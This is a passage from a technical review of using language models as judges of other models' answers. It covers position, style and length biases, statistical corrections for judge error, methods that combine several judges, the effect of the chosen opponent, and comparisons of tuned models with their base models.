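He measured biases separately on 375 constructed pairs. Some were the pairs of identical answers described earlier, on which position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. Others presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings, bold text and lists. For length, he compared answers averaging 64 words with versions averaging 178 words that were meant to add no facts. The style and length bias scores are the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer version minus the share for the plain or shorter one, so an unbiased judge scores zero. The table shows both biases with the simple prompt, and length bias with the combined method.

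| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Length bias, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 |

With the simple prompt, three judges preferred longer answers, Claude leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when the extra length was useful. When comparing a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

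Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the style pairs to test whether people also prefer Markdown. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. But the two raters agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and two people are too few for a precise human baseline.

Agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench was as follows.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
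|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The order swap alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points, but this gain was not significant after correction for the 20 comparisons between methods. The combined method raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude, and both gains were significant after correction. Flash reached the highest agreement of any judge for about $0.001 per comparison, a fifteenth of Claude's cost. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

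Soumik, an independent researcher working alone, contradicts himself twice. He writes that all five judges prefer concise answers, but his tables show three preferring longer ones. He also reports in some places that three improvements remain significant after correction, and in others that two do. The difference seems to come from using two statistical tests, since Claude's gain from reasoning alone is significant under only one of them. The combined method's gains for Flash and Claude are significant under both. He ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so newer judges may respond differently.

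### What the higher agreement consists of

Agreement rose without a general fall in bias. The combined method increased the length-bias score for four of the five judges. Claude's agreement improved the most, yet its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Each measurement used only 50 pairs, so the individual changes are uncertain, but they don't suggest that Claude agreed with people more because it had become less biased. If the people who labelled the MT-Bench pairs tended to like longer answers, a stronger preference for length could even have increased agreement.

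Part of the higher agreement comes from ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie. Soumik counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label exactly, so a judge that always picked a winner could agree on at most 76% of pairs. With the simple prompt, Flash returned only 17 ties. The swap raised the number to 51, and the combined method raised it to 65.

Apart from random variation between calls, an order swap scored this way can only turn a win into a tie, so it can raise agreement only on pairs that people called a tie. If the wins it removes are split evenly between the two models, the win rate stays the same. The combined method, by contrast, reduced Claude's ties from 98 to 50, so Claude's agreement must have improved because it matched the human choice of winner more often.

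The scoring rule also explains why the swap did worse on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. A tie is never correct on these pairs, and all five judges lost agreement, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik advises against swapping on such data, which makes sense if every pair needs a winner. But the advice does not apply to a win rate that counts ties as half, because swapping and random ordering then give the same expected win rate.

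### Judges that reason before choosing

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Claude far more than it helped the other judges. Claude's agreement rose by 7.3 points on MT-Bench, where the other four judges gained at most 2 points, and by 13.0 points on LLMBar. Its style bias fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested models that can write out their reasoning or answer directly. Comparing the same model in both modes separates the effect of reasoning from that of using a better model. They used three small Qwen 3 models and RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

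| Type of pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning took less than twice as much computation on average. With it, 91.3% of verdicts stayed the same after an order swap, up from 83.4%. On safety questions, a detailed rubric without reasoning did better still, at 95.3%. Reasoning barely helped the smallest model with difficult chat or safety, where its accuracy remained below 50%.

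The large improvement on difficult chat is encouraging for comparisons between similar models. But RewardBench's labels record which answer in each pair is better, while MT-Bench's record which one people chose. A judge that catches more errors will do better on RewardBench but may not match human choices more often when the difference is a matter of taste.

### Judges trained to ignore biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges by adding one of 12 misleading cues to each human-labelled pair, such as ornate formatting, a confident tone or a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. It then counts how many of a judge's correct verdicts the cue reverses.

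Three reasoning models had some of the lowest reversal rates, from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12.3% for o4-mini. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps judges resist the cues. However, Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model that does not reason at length before answering, had a rate of 12.4%, so general ability may explain much of the result. The single-model comparison by Jayarao and colleagues is better evidence that reasoning has an effect.

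They also trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts on pairs where the worse answer had a misleading cue. For comparison, they trained another copy the same way without those pairs.

| Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with cues added | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Without the biased pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
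| With the biased pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Training with the biased pairs cut reversals by more than half but barely changed agreement with the original human labels. On four other benchmarks, the resulting judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the one trained without those pairs, although it still beat the untrained model on all four.

The trained judge was also more accurate with the cues than without them, so it may have learned to count them against an answer rather than to ignore them. The cue favoured the worse answer in the training pairs and in most of the test. Such a judge would penalise a tuned model for adding bold text even when its content was better, which could hide a real gain.

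### More judges and a few human comparisons

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If $k$ judges all have an error correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

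independent judges. For ten judges this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate what the judges get wrong together.

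*DIAL* also combines several judges with a limited number of human comparisons, but it separates the effect of answer order from other disagreements with people. For each judge, it estimates a score for every model and a single order effect. It then identifies what the judges' scores share and the main ways they differ, and uses the human comparisons to find the mix of these patterns that best matches people's choices. It removes the order effect first because judges without position bias can still prefer different answers from people.

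Using patterns from the judges reduces the number of human labels needed to rank many models. With $N$ models, human comparisons alone must determine $N-1$ score differences. If $d$ patterns from the judges are enough to describe human preferences, only $d$ numbers need to be estimated. For 20 models and one shared pattern, that is one number instead of 19, and the expected error from the same number of human comparisons falls in proportion.

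If people care about something that none of the patterns captures, relying on the patterns adds an error that more human labels do not remove. *DIAL* therefore weights the judges' evidence by how well it predicts human comparisons left out of the fit. It reports good rankings from few human labels on three human-preference benchmarks, with over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges.

Ranking one tuned model against its base, however, requires estimating only one difference, so reducing it to one pattern leaves just as much to estimate. The method is more useful to a developer choosing among many tuned versions.

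### Correcting the win rate for judge error

An evaluator can measure how often the judge errs in each direction and adjust the win rate, without improving the judge. Ignoring ties, let $\theta$ be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the tuned answer. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the chance that it picks the tuned answer when people do, and its specificity $q_0$ is the chance that it picks the base answer when people do.

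The judge reports a win for the tuned model either correctly, on a share $q_1\theta$ of the prompts, or mistakenly, on a share $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. The observed win rate is therefore

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which pairs to have people label. The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the judge guesses, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which makes the denominator zero.

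The table shows what an observed win rate of 60% would mean with four judges. Each judge would be right 80% of the time if people preferred the two models' answers equally often.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 83.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 66.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 41.7% |

If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the true win rate is higher than the observed 60%, because random mistakes pull the result towards 50%. If its errors favour the tuned model, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an observed 60% means that people have no preference between the models. With the last judge, it means that people prefer the base model.

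### Why overall accuracy cannot settle the question

The true win rate equals the observed win rate, minus the share of prompts on which the judge wrongly picked the tuned answer, plus the share on which it wrongly picked the base answer. The judge's overall accuracy gives only the sum of these two shares. If the observed win rate is 60% and the judge is right on 80% of the same prompts, it is wrong on the other 20%. The true win rate could then be anywhere from 40%, if every error favoured the tuned model, to 80%, if every error favoured the base model.

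A judge's accuracy alone guarantees that the tuned model really wins only if the judge's error rate is smaller than the model's observed margin over 50%. An observed win rate of 60% therefore requires a judge that is right more than 90% of the time. Even the 64.5% that Najafi and Fyshe reported for their best DPO version of Llama 3 would require accuracy above 85.5%. These thresholds assume the worst case, in which every error favors the tuned model, but the biases described in earlier sections can push errors strongly in one direction. When a tuned model writes longer answers, a judge biased toward length will often score its losses as wins and rarely do the reverse.

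*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same general point about comparing two prompts. A judge validated on average may preserve, exaggerate or reverse the difference between them, so researchers should validate it for that comparison.

A judge can also show a false gain on a benchmark with a fixed opponent if its error rates differ between the base and tuned models. Suppose people prefer each model's answers to the opponent's on 30% of prompts. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both models, but its specificity is 0.8 for the base model and 0.7 for the tuned one. The judge will then prefer the base model's answers on 38% of prompts and the tuned model's on 45%, an apparent gain of 7 points when the true gain is zero. If the error rates were the same for both models, a real gain would only shrink. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8, a true gain of 10 points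 would appear as 6.

Differences in a judge's error rates can also work against the tuned model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges that marked answers right or wrong overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overstatement arose partly because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. If tuning made a model more accurate, this pattern would hide some of the improvement. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers.

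### How many human labels the correction needs

Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from pairs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the corrected estimate varies in large samples when the labelled pairs are separate from the test prompts. Its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}$$

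where $n$ is the number of test prompts, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled pairs on which people preferred the tuned and base answers. The fraction in front makes the estimate very unstable for a weak judge.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from the win rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to refine it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula as

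$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the tuned model's win rate on the labelled pairs according to humans, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is its win rate on those pairs according to the judge, and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ is its win rate on the test prompts according to the judge. If the judge picks the tuned model more often on the test prompts than on the labelled pairs, the estimate rises. The weight $\lambda$ minimises the variance, so it is near zero when the judge's verdicts barely predict human choices.

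Suppose a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 reports a 60% win rate on 805 prompts, and people label 200 further pairs from the same two models. The 95% margins of error would be approximately:

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60.0% | ±3.4 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 66.7% | ±6.5 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 66.7% | ±10.8 points |
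| PPI++ | 66.7% | ±5.6 points |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true win rate. The correction for sensitivity and specificity is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors and not to estimate the win rate directly. PPI++ uses the labels for both purposes, and in this example the judge's 805 verdicts add about as much precision as 70 extra human labels would.

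The correction for sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the human labels come from an earlier comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that its calibration can in principle be reused for other models if the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on that assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Its researchers estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs, which they describe as plausible but untested.

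The assumption is especially doubtful when comparing a tuned model with its base, because the judge's error rates depend on how the two models' answers differ in length, formatting and quality, and preference tuning changes all three. Labels from an earlier comparison may miss the bias the correction is meant to remove. It is therefore safer to have people label a random sample of the answer pairs being compared.

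## Does the result depend on the judge model, its instructions and the opponent?

An evaluator who has corrected for every known bias must still choose a judge model, write its instructions and, for a benchmark, choose a fixed opponent. In the studies below, these choices seldom reversed a clear win, but they often changed the size of the win and sometimes reordered models of similar strength.

### The judge model

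Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare the same four models with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and two of the models under evaluation. Each row of the table gives the models' win rates according to one judge.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
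| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first, so Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked it above themselves. Dubois and colleagues conclude that judges do favour themselves, but that this bias is often smaller than the differences between models. In the clearest example, Claude led Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude was the judge, by 7.7 when GPT-4 Turbo was, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large was.

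The size of a benchmark gain would vary in the same way. The models in the last two columns can stand in for a tuned model and its base because they come from one developer. The stronger one leads by 10.9 points with GPT-4 Turbo, also from that developer, as the judge, but by only 5.4 with Mistral Large and 3.8 with Claude. All three judges favor the same model, though the largest lead is nearly three times the smallest. The stable ranking is also only slightly reassuring, because most of these models are far apart in strength.

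### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Disagreement between judges can be much larger. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judge one another's answers. They converted each judge's share of the 450,000 verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and compared the rating each model gave itself with the average rating it got from the other nine. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 prompts, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. Because Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero point, these percentages do not translate into points of win rate.

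Their correction, UDA, changes how much each verdict counts. An ordinary Elo update is

$$R \leftarrow R + K\,(r - \hat p)$$

where $R$ is a model's rating, $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\hat p$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply. The constant $K$, here 32, sets how far one result moves the rating. UDA replaces $K$ and $r$ with values that a small neural network chooses for each comparison. The network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can discount a verdict when the winner closely resembles what the judge would have written. It needs no human labels, because its training target is the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

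On the second set of prompts, which was not used in training, UDA narrowed the range of self-ratings to between −15% and +4%. It also raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ones from 0.65 to 0.81, which makes a single judge more useful. However, averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator able to run all ten would have done better to average them.

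UDA's main weakness is that it treats the judges' consensus as correct. Suppose three judges overstate a tuned model's win rate by 10, 8 and 0 points. Moving each halfway towards their average error of 6 gives errors of 8, 7 and 3. The total is still 18, and the judge that was right is now wrong by 3 points. If the errors were 10, −8 and 1, the same step would cut the total from 19 to 10. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method, that the total error can never rise, but it falls only when some judges err in opposite directions. Self-preference often produces opposite errors, since each judge favours a different model. But when most judges favour long answers, their errors lean the same way, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce this shared bias.

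When UDA was given no information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another slightly more than under the full method. But their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, which is lower than with no correction.

Averaging verdicts across judges can reverse a result. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example that compares a terse, correct piece of code with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise picks the correct answer 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each pick it 15% of the time. When the verdicts are pooled, the correct answer wins 31% of them, and collecting more verdicts makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

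Yu and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates the ranking the judges share, how closely each judge follows it, and any remaining systematic disagreement. Estimating that disagreement requires at least three items to rank, so the method cannot help when evaluators compare only one tuned model with its base. They can instead report each judge's win rate separately and investigate any large disagreement.

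### The judge's instructions

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) varied the judge and its prompt together. They compared two ways of tuning a model to suit individual users. The standard method, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their own method, P-GRPO, compares each score with past scores for users with similar preferences. Both judges saw the user's profile, a reference answer and the two models' answers. The table gives P-GRPO's win rate over GRPO under a minimal prompt, a more detailed one and one with strict criteria.

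| Task | Judge | Minimal | Detailed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a user's next song (KGRec) | GPT-OSS-120B | 51.8% | 54.6% | 50.1% |
| Describing a user's next song (KGRec) | Gemma 2 27B | 52.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Writing a book review (Goodreads) | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Writing a book review (Goodreads) | Gemma 2 27B | 75.0% | 69.7% | 67.3% |

P-GRPO came out ahead in all twelve cells. Changing the judge or the prompt moved its win rate by up to 5.9 points on the music task and 7.7 on the book task. The music result is fragile because this variation is about as large as its biggest margin over 50%. The margin ranges from 0.1 to 6.0 points, so a researcher who had tried only one combination might have reported a modest win or none. On the book task, the smallest margin is 17.3 points, more than twice the variation, so a comparable change of judge or prompt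 would not erase the win, although its exact size remains uncertain.

The strict prompt produced the lowest music win rate with GPT-OSS as the judge and the highest with Gemma. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on the judge, so an evaluator cannot measure it with one judge and subtract it from another judge's results.

The six music win rates all compare the same two models, so they are not six independent confirmations. They average 53.4%, and distinguishing a true win rate of that size from 50% takes about 830 prompts. The opponent was another tuned model rather than the base model, so the results concern how two methods rank against each other. A comparison of either method with its base model could have a much larger margin and be less sensitive to the prompt.

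Although the totals were stable, the two judges often disagreed about individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52 between them on the music task and 0.46 on the book task. If neither judge declared ties, these values imply that they picked different winners on roughly a quarter of the pairs. The disagreements largely cancelled out in the win rate, as expected if they didn't favor either method.

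Instructing the judge not to choose a winner in some cases can also change the win rate. For UDA, Zhang and colleagues prompted the judge to give a separate verdict on specialised factual questions that it cannot assess. The win rate then depends on whether the evaluator counts those verdicts as ties or excludes them.

### The opponent

Ranking models by their win rates against a fixed opponent works only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A consistent judge can break this rule. Suppose it picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and three answers rank as follows.

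| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Response A beats response B on accuracy and detail, B beats response C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on detail and clarity. If two models wrote A and C and the opponent wrote B, A would win against B and C would lose to B, even though C beats A directly.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM judges give non-transitive verdicts on AlpacaEval. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the judge's preference. The table shows the share of prompts with non-transitive verdicts among three models.

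| Strength of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 3.35% | 21.37% |
| One far ahead, the other two close | 5.96% | 3.60% | 22.48% |
| Two close, the third far behind | 3.98% | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 3.60% | 20.87% |

GPT-4 Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts about twice as often when all three models were close as when they were far apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them at a high rate throughout, apparently because it could hardly tell the answers apart. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict in at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts.

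Most of these cases are combinations such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C, rather than full cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Without that tie band, the rates for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo all fell below 3%.

Judging in both orders, rather than in a single random order, cut GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive verdicts by 17% to 44%. Giving the judge a checklist reduced them slightly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but its verdicts less transitive. Allowing ties made the judge more sensitive to order and its verdicts less transitive.

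GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all the prompts, formed no cycles among 20 models, but the choice of opponent still affected the ranking. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo tied when compared directly. Against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o scored 68% and GPT-4 Turbo 67%, while against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo led by 72% to 68%. With gaps this small, a slight change in the judge's verdicts can change a model's rank, and some of the gaps may be sampling error.

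*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 opponents on the second version of Arena-Hard. It found that the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge, and that the best and worst models made poor opponents. One likely reason is that results against an opponent that nearly always wins or loses give little information about which of two other models is better. Estimating a model's log-odds of winning to the same precision takes about five times as many prompts at a 5% win rate as at 50%. The paper also found that benchmarks of the usual size cannot reliably separate models of similar strength.

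### Comparing every model with every other

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament. The judge compares every pair of models, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the results gives each of them a single strength score. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting ranking and Chatbot Arena's over the 20 models.

| Method | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
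| AlpacaEval's fixed opponent | 0.814 | 0.950 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.964 |

Removing the fixed opponent improved agreement with Arena's style-controlled ranking less than controlling for length did. That ranking may favour the length-controlled versions, although Liu and colleagues found no such advantage with a later set of models.

A round robin of 20 models requires 190 pairings. Xu and colleagues add a model by choosing each new opponent to be close to the model's estimated strength, much like a binary search. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes about five comparisons per new model instead of 20, with almost no loss of accuracy.

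A developer with one tuned model can compare it directly with its base, without a tournament or a third model. A round robin is more useful with several tuned versions. Four versions and their base make ten pairings, which would show whether each version beats the base and how the versions rank.

### Converting benchmark win rates into a direct one

Many papers report only benchmark scores. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a tuned model that wins at a rate $p_T$ and a base model that wins at a rate $p_B$ against the same opponent have an implied direct win rate of

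$$w = \frac{p_T(1-p_B)}{p_T(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_T)}$$

For a base model at 20% and a tuned model at 30%, the implied direct win rate is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. In experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, one version of Gemma rose from 40.2% to 58.6% after DPO, which implies a direct win rate of about 68%. With length control, it rose from 48.4% to 55.3%, which implies about 57%.

The win rates that Xu and colleagues published include direct comparisons, so they can be used to check the formula. Llama 3.1 405B beat Llama 3 70B 58% of the time. The table shows the win rate that would be inferred from each model's results against five other opponents.

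| Opponent | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3 70B | Gain | Implied direct win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Large | 31% | 27% | 4 points | 55% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 38% | 33% | 5 points | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 32% | 7 points | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 42% | 34% | 8 points | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63% | 54% | 9 points | 59% |

The benchmark gain more than doubles from the first opponent to the last, although the two models and the judge stay the same. The implied direct win rate varies much less and stays within about 3 points of the real one.

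The formula does worse when the opponent is very weak or very strong. Against the weakest model in the set, the two Llamas won 94% and 91% of the time, which implies that the first would beat the second 61% of the time. Because the published figures are rounded to the nearest percentage point, the implied rate could be anywhere from 57% to 64% from rounding alone.

The formula can also fail when the prompts vary greatly in difficulty, even if the judge is perfectly transitive. Suppose tuning adds 1 to a model's log-odds of winning on every prompt, so it beats its base 73% of the time. If the base model beats the benchmark's opponent 12% of the time on half the prompts and 88% on the other half, its benchmark win rate is 50%. The tuned model wins 27% and 95% on the two halves, for an average of 61%. The formula would then give a direct win rate of 61%, which is 12 points too low.

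The prompt term in the AlpacaEval regression reduces this problem. Dubois and colleagues point out that the fitted regression can predict the length-controlled win rate between any two models on the leaderboard. But it still represents each model's advantage as a sum of separate terms, which assumes that preferences are transitive. If the judge's choices depend on accuracy when it compares the tuned model with the opponent, but only on formatting when it compares the tuned model with its base, neither calculation will predict the result of the direct comparison.

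### What to report

For another team to reproduce a win rate, the evaluator should state:

- Judge version: the exact release and sampling settings. Xu and colleagues, for instance, specify gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 rather than just GPT-4o mini.
- Prompt: the full text, including any criteria and any instruction about when not to pick a winner.
- Order rule: whether the judge saw each pair in a fixed order, a random order or both, and how the evaluator combined the two verdicts.
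- Tie rule: what counted as a tie and whether ties counted half or dropped out.
- Opponent: the exact version of the model whose answers the judge saw on the other side, whether that was the base model or a third model.

AlpacaEval's leaderboard publishes every model's answers, so Xu and colleagues could rerun the comparisons with new judges and opponents without generating the answers again.

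## What happened when tuned models were compared with their starting models under stricter judging?

Five studies compared tuned models with their starting models and corrected for answer order, corrected for length, or used human raters. Most of the tuned models still won. However, one small gain disappeared after a length correction, some models did clearly worse than the ones they started from, and a few apparent losses turned into gains. No study combined human raters, an order swap, a length correction and a judge unrelated to the training labels, so at least one known source of bias remains uncontrolled in each result.

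### Two judges, both orders

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, applied the strictest rule for counting a win. They tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Computing such a model's exact probability for an answer is impractical, so they used estimates of a lower bound on the log-probability.

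Their method is a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. With the settings behind the main results, the loss for one answer $y$ is

$$1-\sigma\big(\beta\,g\,[\hat s(y)-\bar s]\big)$$

where $g$ is 1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. The term $\hat s(y)$ is the estimated version of $s(y)$ from the DPO loss, and $\bar s$ is its average over the current batch of training examples. The loss falls when a good answer gains more probability than the batch average, relative to the starting model, or when a bad answer gains less.

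The two models then answered test prompts from the same two datasets that supplied the training data. The researchers scored each judge's verdicts by the consistent-verdict rule. In the two-judge vote, a model won only if both judges favoured it in both orders, and any other result counted as a tie.

| Test prompts from | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini | Two-judge vote | 90% interval for the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
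| kto-mix-14k | 65.9% | 63.8% | 63.1% | 61.2% to 64.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.3% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 60.1% to 62.7% |

The UltraFeedback test set has 2,000 prompts. The kto-mix-14k set has 750 good and 750 bad answers, but the published intervals are too wide for 1,500 independent prompts; their width is consistent with 750.

The vote gives a slightly lower win rate than either judge alone because its tie rule counts a win paired with a tie as a tie. On kto-mix-14k, the average of the two judges is 64.8%, 1.8 points above the vote, only because wins paired with ties outnumbered losses paired with ties by about 7 prompts in 100.

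The tuned models also beat the starting model under different training settings. Jindal and colleagues compared three pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair including the batch average in the loss and the other leaving it out. Leaving it out lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points, but the six tuned models' win rates still ranged from 55.5% to 65.9%.

These results make it unlikely that answer order or one judge's quirks produced the win. They are weaker evidence against preference leakage, because both judges come from OpenAI, whose GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback answers. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the dataset's preferred answers beat the starting model's 61.6% of the time, and its rejected answers did so 40.0% of the time. The judge's preferences therefore often match the labels, so a model trained on those labels should score well with it even if people are less impressed.

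Length is the larger gap in the controls. In the earlier worked example of length control, longer answers added 0.61 to the log-odds of winning. Removing an effect of that size would lower a 63.1% win rate to about 48%. Both models were limited to 512 tokens, which restricts how much their answers could differ in length, but a difference well below 512 tokens could still matter.

Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the test data. LLaDA 1.5, which other researchers tuned on about 350,000 pairs from different sources, also beat the same starting model, winning 57.2% of the time on kto-mix-14k and 60.3% on UltraFeedback. The new model's win rate was 8.7 points higher than LLaDA 1.5's on kto-mix-14k but only 2.0 points higher on UltraFeedback, so its 65.9% on kto-mix-14k may not carry over to other kinds of prompts.

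### How much depends on the checkpoint

Najafi and Fyshe did correct for length, and one of their two judges came from a company other than OpenAI. The 64.5% already discussed for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the best result from 15 checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from five passes through the training data at each of three values of $\beta$.

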